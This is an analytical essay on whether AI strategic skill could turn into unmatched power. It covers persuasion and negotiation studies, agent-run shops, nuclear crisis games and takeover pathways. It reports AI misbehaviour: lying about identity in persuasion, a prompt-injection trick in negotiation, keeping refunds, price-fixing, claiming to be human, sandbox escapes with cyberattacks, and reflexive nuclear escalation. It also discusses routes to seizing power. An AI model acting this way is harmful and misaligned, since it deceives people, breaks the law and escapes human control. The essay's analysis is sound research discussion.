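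None of these experiments tested whether an AI system could earn someone's trust over many meetings or hold a coalition together. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. A union leader or a family doctor would be much harder to out-persuade than a stranger canvassing in a chat window.

### Forethought's reply

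In October 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a detailed reply by Linch, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch (2026) accepts that AI robustly beat the experts in these experiments, but places its overall persuasive ability somewhere between the median person and the median professional on a scale with two higher levels. One is for the best people in the world at some kind of persuasion, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person, and the other is for abilities meaningfully beyond theirs.

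The low placement depends partly on Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which includes deception, relationship-building, capturing attention, shaping what large groups take for granted and even inventing new religions. An AI system could be better than any debater at a 14-minute text conversation and still fall well short of professionals at most of these. Forethought hardly disagrees with Hackenburg and colleagues about the facts on this point.

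Linch's first objection to the experiments themselves is that each conversation was a single session. The September follow-up partly addresses this by showing that the effect of one session fades. It cannot show whether ten sessions would have a lasting effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work.

Linch also objects that the paper overstates its result because the canvassers and the AI were competing for fractions of a pound. Nothing in the experiment answers this objection. AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors in its earlier work for the charity, or about £36.50 per donor, so its canvassers were used to asking for much more than anyone in the experiment could give. Persuading someone to give a few pence of a bonus may have little to do with persuading them to give £36.50 of their own money.

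Linch gives the most weight to the objection that AI persuasion has had little visible effect in the world. If AI were as persuasive as a professional, we would expect to see more of its influence by now. Experiments like these cannot settle the matter because they pay people for their attention.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, but they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about AI's persuasive skill, since many other things decide an election and advertisements don't test how well AI persuades in conversation. One campaign's use of chatbots to canvass voters by text message is more telling, because only 1.7 per cent of the voters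 it targeted replied.

This low response rate is compatible with the strong results in experiments. In the American election study that Vanguard reports, about one participant in 25 switched their stated voting intention. At this response rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would talk to 1,700 of them, and if its chatbot did equally well with that group, it would change about 68 votes. That could matter in a very close race, but it would not visibly transform politics.

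Reaching people costs money even when an AI system does the persuading. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This is a useful saving, but a campaign using traditional methods could make up for it with twice the budget.

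Experiments may also underestimate AI. In an internal OpenAI test cited by Linch, GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model on the forum without telling its users, and it reached the 98th percentile. Its posts freely included lies, for example that the writer was a trauma counsellor or a victim of rape. Ethical experiments rule out such lies, which a fraudster would be willing to use. Still, people come to that forum to hear opposing arguments, so these results do not show that AI can persuade someone who would rather not listen.

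Forethought's doubts about real-world influence seem justified, but the lack of visible effects is poor evidence about how well AI persuades once someone is listening. It may mostly reflect how few people listen and how few organisations have used good systems well. An AI that already has an audience, such as a chatbot that millions of people consult every day, would not have the problem of people leaving its text messages unanswered.

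### Persuading people against their own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, just as they predicted for forecasting elections. They stressed the condition about self-interest. In many tests of persuasion, participants lose nothing by changing their minds, and in others they give up only a small donation, which people often make voluntarily anyway.

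By that standard, the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide little evidence against the prediction. A participant loses nothing by becoming more favourable to the monarchy, and most people would not regret the next day that they had given 17 pence more to Save the Children. One result does count slightly against the prediction. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who had started out less favourable to a policy (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, against 3.7 at the 75th), so initial disagreement did not protect people from it. This is only slight evidence because people can disagree with a policy without having anything to lose by changing their minds.

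An experiment with quizzes came closer to testing the prediction. Quiz takers could earn money by answering well, and persuaders tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did better than paid human persuaders in both directions. Its persuasion affected what the quiz takers earned, so AI did get people to act against their financial interest. However, the human persuaders were online workers, while the prediction is about trained people, and the quiz takers did not know that the bad advice would cost them money. Convincing someone of a wrong quiz answer is probably much easier than getting them to hand over their savings.

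*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tests whether models will try to persuade someone to do something obviously harmful, such as join the terrorist group ISIS. When asked, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both sympathetic and coercive arguments. The test does not measure whether such arguments work, and no ethical experiment could allow them to succeed.

Researchers could run a milder test by giving participants £50 to keep, having AI systems and experienced salespeople try to sell them an overpriced insurance policy, and refunding everyone afterwards. If the AI systems sold far more policies than the salespeople, that would cast serious doubt on the prediction. Until someone runs a test like this, the prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted, although the results on ordinary persuasion make it harder to defend than it was in 2025.

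### Negotiation

Negotiation differs from persuasion because the other side also wants something and can walk away. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025, published in PNAS in 2026) describes the largest study of AI negotiators, a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT. Participants from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times, over deals ranging from a simple sale to contracts with several issues.

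The researchers scored each agent on how often it reached a deal, how much value it won for itself, how much value the two sides created together, and how satisfied the opposing agent said it was. They also had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for dominance, and rated warmth in a similar way. Warm agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents that reached a deal won more for themselves but created less value overall.

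Warmth helped largely because an agent that fails to reach a deal wins nothing. Suppose one agent takes 60 per cent of the value in every deal but reaches a deal only half the time, while another takes 50 per cent and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The first averages 30 per cent and the second 40. According to a press release from GlobeNewswire (2026), opponents kept walking away from an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to use ruthless tactics. "Therapist 2.0" combined both traits, with instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal.

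The scoring also favoured warmth to some extent, because the final ranking counted opponents' satisfaction. An agent called "Inject+Voss" won the most value by sending opponents a fake system instruction that tricked them into listing their best offers, but it came in the bottom 4 per cent for opponents' satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. The overall winner prepared systematically before every negotiation, working out its aims, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away.

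None of this shows whether AI negotiates better than people, because the agents in the tournament negotiated only with one another. One of them could have come first even if they all negotiated poorly. They also ran on the same underlying model, so the differences between them came from instructions that people had written. In a sense, the competition measured which people were best at briefing a negotiator. The fake system instruction would not have worked on a human buyer, who would have found it strange.

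Studies with human negotiators are smaller and less favourable to AI. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several small OpenAI models in a sale where the seller could accept as little as $225,000 and the midpoint between the two sides' limits was $230,000. People typically settled at the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted towards $225,000 whether buying or selling, although that is an excellent price for a buyer and the worst acceptable one for a seller. Some of the AI sellers also revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. These were cheap models even in 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

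*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) tested people, language models and a simpler kind of statistical agent in the same trading game. According to a review of the field, *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), groups of people and groups of language models created about the same total value, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A negotiator who always gives way can help create plenty of value and keep very little of it, so equal totals do not imply equal skill. The models' caution could leave them with a smaller share against a tough human opponent.

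Meta's system Cicero bargained with human players in the game Diplomacy in 2022, but outside such games there seems to be no good published test of a leading model against professional negotiators with real money at stake. A professional negotiating against an AI would probably have AI help too. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes work by Curhan and the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch, who distinguish an AI that bargains on someone's behalf from one that advises or coaches a human negotiator. Curhan thinks the most promising uses complement human judgement. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, so they may already have some of the data for a better comparison. They could compare the terms these agents obtain with the terms their own buyers obtained from similar suppliers, and check a year later which suppliers had stayed.

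## Planning and acting over long periods

The firm in the market-entry example needs a good forecast and a persuasive salesperson, but it also has to keep its prices, contracts and loans consistent with one another for two years while the incumbent tries to ruin the plan. The argument's second premise is that AI's component skills combine to make it better at this kind of sustained action. They have done so in games. In more open tasks, AI systems have improved quickly from a poor start, but no published test seems to show one outperforming skilled people at running a real operation for as long as a year.

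### Games

In Go, both players see the whole board, so the hard part is looking ahead and judging positions that nobody can calculate to the end. AlphaGo did this well enough to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, mixed bluffs with honest bets in proportions that left an opponent little to exploit. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and may break their promises. Meta's Cicero predicted what each player would do, chose its own moves and wrote messages to fit them. Over 40 games in an online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average.

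Planning, bluffing and alliance-building are all strategic skills, but game-playing AI systems learned them under unusually helpful conditions. The rules list every legal move, nobody can dispute the final score, and a program can always start again. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played nearly five million games against itself in three days, whereas a firm can enter a given market for the first time only once.

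Even with all that practice, superhuman Go programs can lose to opponents that play badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems, and these programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). In the best-known attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack also works on other superhuman programs, and human experts can learn to use it without a computer's help.

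KataGo's developers could not train the weakness away. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring attack.

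A program can have this weakness and still have a high average win rate. Suppose it always loses from one kind of position and wins from all others, and that this position arises by chance in one game in 10,000. The program wins 99.99 per cent of its games against ordinary opponents, but none against an opponent who can steer every game into that position. Practice against copies of itself may never reveal the problem, because the copies have the same weakness and don't steer games into that position.

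A strategically superhuman system could have weaknesses that much less capable people could exploit. Researchers found such a weakness in the Go program KataGo by playing it over and over, but a regulator or a rival firm may meet an AI strategist only once. Institutions would have a better chance of finding its weaknesses if they could run many private trials against a copy, so access to the system for testing may matter more than matching its intelligence. An AI agent might also be able to find an institution's weaknesses by rehearsing against a model of it.

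### Eight years at a battery company

Business schools use exercises that are more open than a board game but still produce a score. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on one of them, Back Bay Battery, in which the player manages a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in about 20 per cent. Each year the player submits 14 numbers, which set prices, sales forecasts and research spending.

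Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the old battery whatever the player does. The supercapacitor can replace that income, but only after several years of concentrated investment, and the early spending lowers profits and may not lead to a breakthrough. A player who invests too much too soon runs out of money. The simulation also "fires" players who make losses three years in a row or whose sales fall too far short of their forecasts.

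Some models would have recognized the exercise from their training data. When given its name and asked how to win, four of six gave answers that matched public teaching materials. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, products and markets and rewrote the briefing. After these changes, none of the six could give useful advice.

The human comparison used the first attempts of 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did best. The more advanced GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 did worse than both the earlier models and the students, largely because they protected the old battery and neglected the new one. In one explanation, GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new technology because of its long lead times.

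This decline depends partly on how Allen and McDonald defined success. They rescaled cumulative profit, cumulative revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology so that each ran from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best, then took the average. A run that scored 1 for profit, 0.2 for revenue and 0 for the new technology would get 0.4, less than a run that scored 0.6 on all three. The advanced models tended to do well on profit, and the standard instructions did not tell them to value anything else. The students weren't told either, but they were taking a course on this kind of disruption.

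Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the emerging technology, to test whether they had merely misunderstood the aim. GPT-5 and its peers improved slightly but still did worse than the lighter models had under the original instructions. o3-mini, which had balanced the two businesses well without this instruction, now overspent on the new one and was often fired. So the weakness was probably more than a misunderstanding, though a cleaner test would tell both models and students how the final score is calculated.

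The results show that a language model can make sensible, connected decisions over eight rounds of an unfamiliar exercise, and that progress in mathematics or science does not guarantee progress on this kind of task. They provide less evidence about how models deal with opponents, because the simulated competitors follow a script. The test also includes no models newer than late 2025.

### Running a shop

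Running a vending machine has become a common test of whether an AI agent can stay competent over long periods. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs one simulated machine, ordering stock from suppliers by email and keeping the machine filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it could not stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and then sent emergency emails protesting that the business was still being charged fees.

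The second version, also created by the testing company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The article describes a contest between three models, so this figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

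That is rapid progress, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Opus 5's balance is about 18 per cent of that. The estimate is a calculation, though, which assumes that a good strategy earns about $206 a day for 302 days. Nobody seems to have published scores for experienced shopkeepers playing the whole year, and they might also fall well short of $63,000.

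Some of the models' income came from conduct that a real business might later be penalised for. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, and it fixed the price of bottled water with a competitor. In the later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The models were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Outside a simulation, price-fixing can lead to prosecution, so a balance earned this way overstates how well the strategy would work for a real business.

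*AutoVend* (2026) makes a stricter comparison. It gives an agent a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Stock earns nothing until it reaches a machine, and every visit to a machine costs money. Four of the five AI agents did worse than a program following fixed rules for managing stock. A good rule can be very simple, such as refilling a machine to a set level whenever its stock falls below a threshold.

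Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, managed by a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius. The shop started as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad, and it lost money in the first phase. Staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, improved the instructions and added better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. As a result, it quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times.

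Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

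Claudius coped much better with honest customers than with people trying to trick it. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that such contracts have been illegal in the United States since 1958. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also tested the system, and Futurism reports that an agent they gave $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

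As with KataGo, average performance improved much faster than resistance to an adversary. The staff spent months looking for ways to fool the manager. Most shops do not have customers that determined, but large companies do have rivals like that. Anthropic did not have a person run the same shop for comparison, so the project shows that the agents improved but not how far behind people they were. In April 2026, Andon Labs began a longer trial by opening a boutique in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease.

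### Simulated nuclear crises

Running a shop tests a model's persistence, but the opponents mostly want lower prices. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) put models in a contest where each side's best move depended on what the other would do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

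The table leaves out the three games that models played against copies of themselves, except in the last column.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

In games without deadlines, Claude succeeded by managing its reputation over many turns. At low stakes its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, so opponents had reason to believe it. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without deadlines and lost them all, but when a deadline made defeat final, it escalated sharply near the end.

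The overall ranking means little. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, but a player evenly matched with its opponents would win at least 8 about 19 per cent of the time. The reversals under deadlines are harder to attribute to chance. For Claude, and separately for GPT-5.2, a split this uneven between games with and without deadlines would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. But Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might have caused the change.

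The losses help show whether component skills combine. In one game, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, yet it predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat. GPT-5.2 then destroyed Gemini. In another, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 escalated and won. Each losing model had identified the danger, or had evidence of it, but did not act accordingly.

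No person played in these games, so they can't show whether AI is a better or worse crisis strategist than a human leader. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's own games, no model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of those cases an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice. A real leader who never considered a concession would be dangerous and probably a poor strategist, since a small concession can sometimes prevent a much larger loss. But the games presented only a simulated crisis with a winner and a loser, which may have made fighting on look more sensible than it would be in a real one.

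### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted measure of how long AI agents can work comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter, is defined the same way.

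METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. Its odds are even at 16 hours, two to one at 8 hours and four to one at 4 hours, so its 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks shorter than about ten minutes.

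A time horizon also measures how much work a task involves, which has little to do with how long a strategy takes to unfold. An agent might do 16 hours of human programming in one hour, but it cannot make the incumbent's two-year supply contract expire sooner. Programming tasks also usually have a clear goal and quick feedback, so the agent can run its code, see the error and try again. The firm may learn only in the second year that it chose the wrong customers in the first. It also has a competitor working against it, whereas nobody in a programming task is trying to make the code fail.

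Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the 50 per cent horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in seven doublings, or a little over two years. That would transform software development, but it would not show whether the same agent could keep a coalition together for a year.

### How errors add up

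Long plans are difficult partly because small failure rates accumulate. If all n steps of a plan have to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the plan succeeds with probability rⁿ. A plan with 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of success if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and about a 90 per cent chance if each is 99.9 per cent reliable. An increase of 0.9 percentage points in reliability, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, therefore more than doubles the chance of completing the plan.

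Noticing and repairing errors can have the same effect. Suppose an agent still makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage. Only 0.1 per cent of steps are then left with an uncorrected mistake, so the plan again succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that catches and fixes half its mistakes succeeds about 61 per cent of the time.

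Some mistakes can't be undone, such as signing a bad contract or revealing a plan to a rival. If the agent catches 90 per cent of its mistakes but can repair only 80 per cent of those it catches, it fixes 72 per cent of all its mistakes. The remaining error rate is 0.28 per cent a step, and the plan succeeds about 76 per cent of the time.

This explains why the procedure helped Claudius so much more than the chief executive did. Checking a price against a supplier's website brings in outside information, which can expose a mistake whatever caused it. A second agent running on the same model is likely to miss many of the first one's mistakes. The same explanation applies to the early Vending-Bench collapse, where the first failure was ordinary and the agent's attempts to deal with it caused most of the damage.

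The calculation underestimates how often good plans succeed, because capable organisations avoid plans in which a single failure is fatal. They keep spare cash, use two suppliers and abandon projects that aren't working, which is why companies full of fallible people can last for decades. The calculation also overestimates how often plans succeed against an opponent, because opponents don't wait for errors to occur at random. The incumbent will look for the firm's weakest step, as the attackers did with KataGo, and an agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable on average may be much less reliable there.

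### Does the advantage shrink over longer periods?

Better reliability would remove many of these failures. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI's advantage over people would still be smaller for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI system able to plan over years. But they doubted that it would have a decisive advantage over people assisted by AI systems that have only short-term goals.

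Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a piece of software or a design for a bridge. But nobody can confidently assess a company's strategy for the next decade until the company has carried it out. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both firms have excellent engineering, so the AI-run firm wins only if its chief executive is much better than the human at setting long-term direction.

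Barak and Edelman think this unlikely, mainly because of unpredictability. Sophisticated forecasts, such as those of the weather, lose their advantage over a simple rule if they look far enough ahead, and Barak and Edelman expect elaborate plans that depend on many moves and countermoves to lose their advantage too. They also cite Swedish army test scores, in which chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in professions such as medicine and engineering. They argue that the leaders should have scored highest if rapid information-processing were the key to leadership.

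It is also hard to train AI systems for long tasks. If a system learns only from the final result of a long series of actions, and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of receiving any useful signal falls exponentially with the number of actions. With a 5 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, about 60 per cent of attempts get through 10 steps, but only about 0.6 per cent get through 100. Game-playing systems could cope because they could return to an earlier position and try another move millions of times, which is impossible with a company or a country.

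When the essay appeared, readers objected, among other things, that the Swedish scores are weak evidence because boards and voters also select leaders for charisma, connections and luck. That selection lowers leaders' average scores even if more intelligence would make every leader better at the job. The scores also cover only the human range, so they provide little evidence about abilities far beyond it.

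Another objection was that power can accumulate even when events are unpredictable, just as money and technology can keep growing for decades. An investor who earns slightly higher returns than everyone else each month will eventually be much richer, without predicting the state of the world in ten years. Similarly, an AI agent could gain a long-term advantage from many short-term successes. One reader suggested that a superintelligent system with no advantage at complex long plans would avoid them and use its skill at something like hacking instead.

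Speed may matter here too. If nobody can forecast the second year of a price war, a good strategist will plan less of it in advance and respond quickly to what happens. An AI chief executive that reviewed every contract and price each morning might do better than a human board that met once a month, even if it could forecast the distant future no better. The human executive could have AI advisers doing the same reviews, which is the comparison Barak and Edelman intended, but then the human might mostly be approving advice. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs alone, and that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once the programs became so strong that a human partner would probably add nothing.

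A reader sympathetic to Barak and Edelman replied that people might keep an advantage because others trust them. For example, a lender or an ally may prefer a firm led by a person with a reputation to lose. This is plausible, and it would mean that the outcome depends as much on how other people respond to AI as on AI's skill.

The tests from 2025 and 2026 fit the claim that long-term strategy is harder for AI than engineering, but they don't show that unpredictability is the reason. In Vending-Bench 2, the models seem to earn far less than they could in a fairly simple market, and in *AutoVend* most agents did worse than a fixed rule. These are ordinary mistakes that better models and procedures could correct. Barak and Edelman's limit would become visible only if AI systems stopped making such mistakes and still did no better than well-advised people.

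Researchers could test this with a real version of Barak and Edelman's two firms. They could give experienced managers and AI agents identical small businesses with the same AI tools for analysis, have them compete in the same market for three years, and repeat the contest in enough towns to average out luck. If the AI-run businesses led after three months but had lost that lead by the third year, the result would support Barak and Edelman. If the lead kept growing, it would be strong evidence for the second premise.

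## Why better strategy may or may not bring power

The argument's third premise is that strategic action by AI brings power that people cannot match or take back. This could be false even if AI systems learned to plan and act better than any human group, because a brilliant strategist can still lose to a rival with more money, better connections or more troops.

An AI system could take power against the wishes of those who hold it, for example by hacking or fraud. People could also give it power by putting it in charge of budgets, staff or weapons. Most sceptical arguments are about AI systems taking power, and they have less force when people give a system power, because it might receive it without planning to.

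### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of unmatched power, enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that what counts as one depends on the situation. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI system could therefore do catastrophic harm without a decisive strategic advantage. It could also control a whole industry or a small country and still be far from having one.

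The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire is a popular example of a small group overpowering a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the empire fell two years later. The Spaniards had better weapons, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. Cortés showed strategic skill in finding and recruiting those allies, but he had not created their resentment or the disease. Against a united and healthy empire, he might have been killed within weeks despite the same skill.

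### From skill to power

An AI agent that started with little would first need resources. Growing $1,000 into the $10 billion that a commenter on benwr's post imagined would take just over 23 doublings. An investor earning 30 per cent a year would need about 61 years. An agent that doubled its money every month would need about two years, but few honest opportunities can still double an investor's money that fast once billions of dollars go into them.

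An AI with better strategy would also need access to bank accounts, computers, factories and people with authority. Agents can sometimes take access that nobody gave them. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and carried out cyberattacks. Keeping unauthorized access is harder than getting it, because an owner who notices can change the passwords or disconnect the machines.

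Speed and copying would help with some of this. A company that wants 1,000 good negotiators has to train them for years, whereas one good AI negotiator can be copied 1,000 times as soon as someone pays for the computers. But the copies cannot make concrete set faster or a court hear a case sooner, and they all have the same blind spots as the original.

Finally, rivals would respond. They could copy the agent's methods, ask a government to restrict it, or join forces. The same commenter guessed in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* that AI strategists would have only a limited advantage at first, because people would use many other AI capabilities against them.

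A plan for gaining power can fail at any of these points, so it makes sense to examine particular plans. An argument that moves directly from greater intelligence to greater power can leave out how the AI would get money and why nobody would turn off its computers. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of blog posts, proposes assessing how plausible each concrete pathway to domination is.

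### A small edge, many times over

Even a small advantage can bring power if an actor can use it often enough. An actor with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of many equal, independent contests will win most of 100 contests about 82 per cent of the time, and most of 1,000 about 99.9 per cent of the time. This is because its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. In 100 contests the actor expects 55 wins, give or take about 5, so bad luck can easily leave it without a majority. In 1,000 it expects 550, give or take about 16.

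An AI system that negotiated thousands of similar supply contracts for a retailer would be in roughly this position, and its small edge would be worth a lot of money. Wars, elections and takeover battles are less like this.

Contests have unequal stakes. If an actor has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 100 contests, but one matters more than the other 99 together, the actor comes out ahead only 55 per cent of the time, however many of the smaller contests it wins.

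The outcomes may also depend on a common cause. Suppose the actor has an even chance of facing conditions that suit its methods, and that it wins 70 per cent of its contests in those conditions and 40 per cent otherwise. It still wins 55 per cent on average, but its chance of winning most of 1,000 contests is now only about half, because the same conditions apply to all of them. Copies of one AI system would be especially exposed to this, since a rival who found a weakness in one copy could use it against all of them, much as attackers did with KataGo.

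A single loss can also be fatal. If an actor has a 0.55 chance of winning each contest and must win every one to survive, its chance of surviving ten is 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 400. A reserve that lets it absorb losses improves its chances a great deal. Suppose each contest is for one unit of wealth, and the actor and its rivals have 100 units between them. If the actor starts with k units, its probability of winning all 100 before going broke is (1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰), where r is 0.45/0.55.

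| Starting wealth | With no edge | With a 55% chance in each contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of 100 | 1% | 18% |
| 5 units | 5% | 63% |
| 10 units | 10% | 87% |

The first row is relevant to the objection, made to benwr, that a clever agent on a laptop with little money achieves little. A small edge makes the poorest actor 18 times as likely to win everything, but that actor still goes broke more than four times out of five. An actor with ten units and the same edge usually wins. A richer rival would try to prevent this by raising the stakes. If it could force the actor to risk all ten units at once, the actor would have a 45 per cent chance of losing everything immediately.

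Opponents can also unite against a leader. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. An actor that beats each of three equal rivals 55 per cent of the time is then about 1.2 times as strong as any one of them. If the three combine and their strengths add up, it beats them only about 29 per cent of the time. Such coalitions are hard to form, however. The second to tenth most powerful countries could probably overpower the first, but they rarely try, partly because they distrust one another. An AI system that was good at persuasion could keep its rivals apart by offering each a separate deal.

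### Better and faster decisions in war

In war, opponents have strong reasons to respond. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the research centre Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that AGI would give a country real military advantages but that they are easy to overstate. He considers better decisions and faster decisions separately.

Better strategy gains less against opponents who learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can cross the mountains by a northern or a southern pass, and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however intelligent it is. But real contests are rarely so symmetrical, and people are bad at being random. The AI system Libratus beat professional poker players even though they also tried to be unpredictable. Unpredictability therefore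 limits what an AI system can gain against a well-prepared opponent, but most opponents are not that well prepared.

Some of the most famous strategic successes were gambles. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Weisiger argues that an AGI might identify the best available gamble, but that the gamble could still fail.

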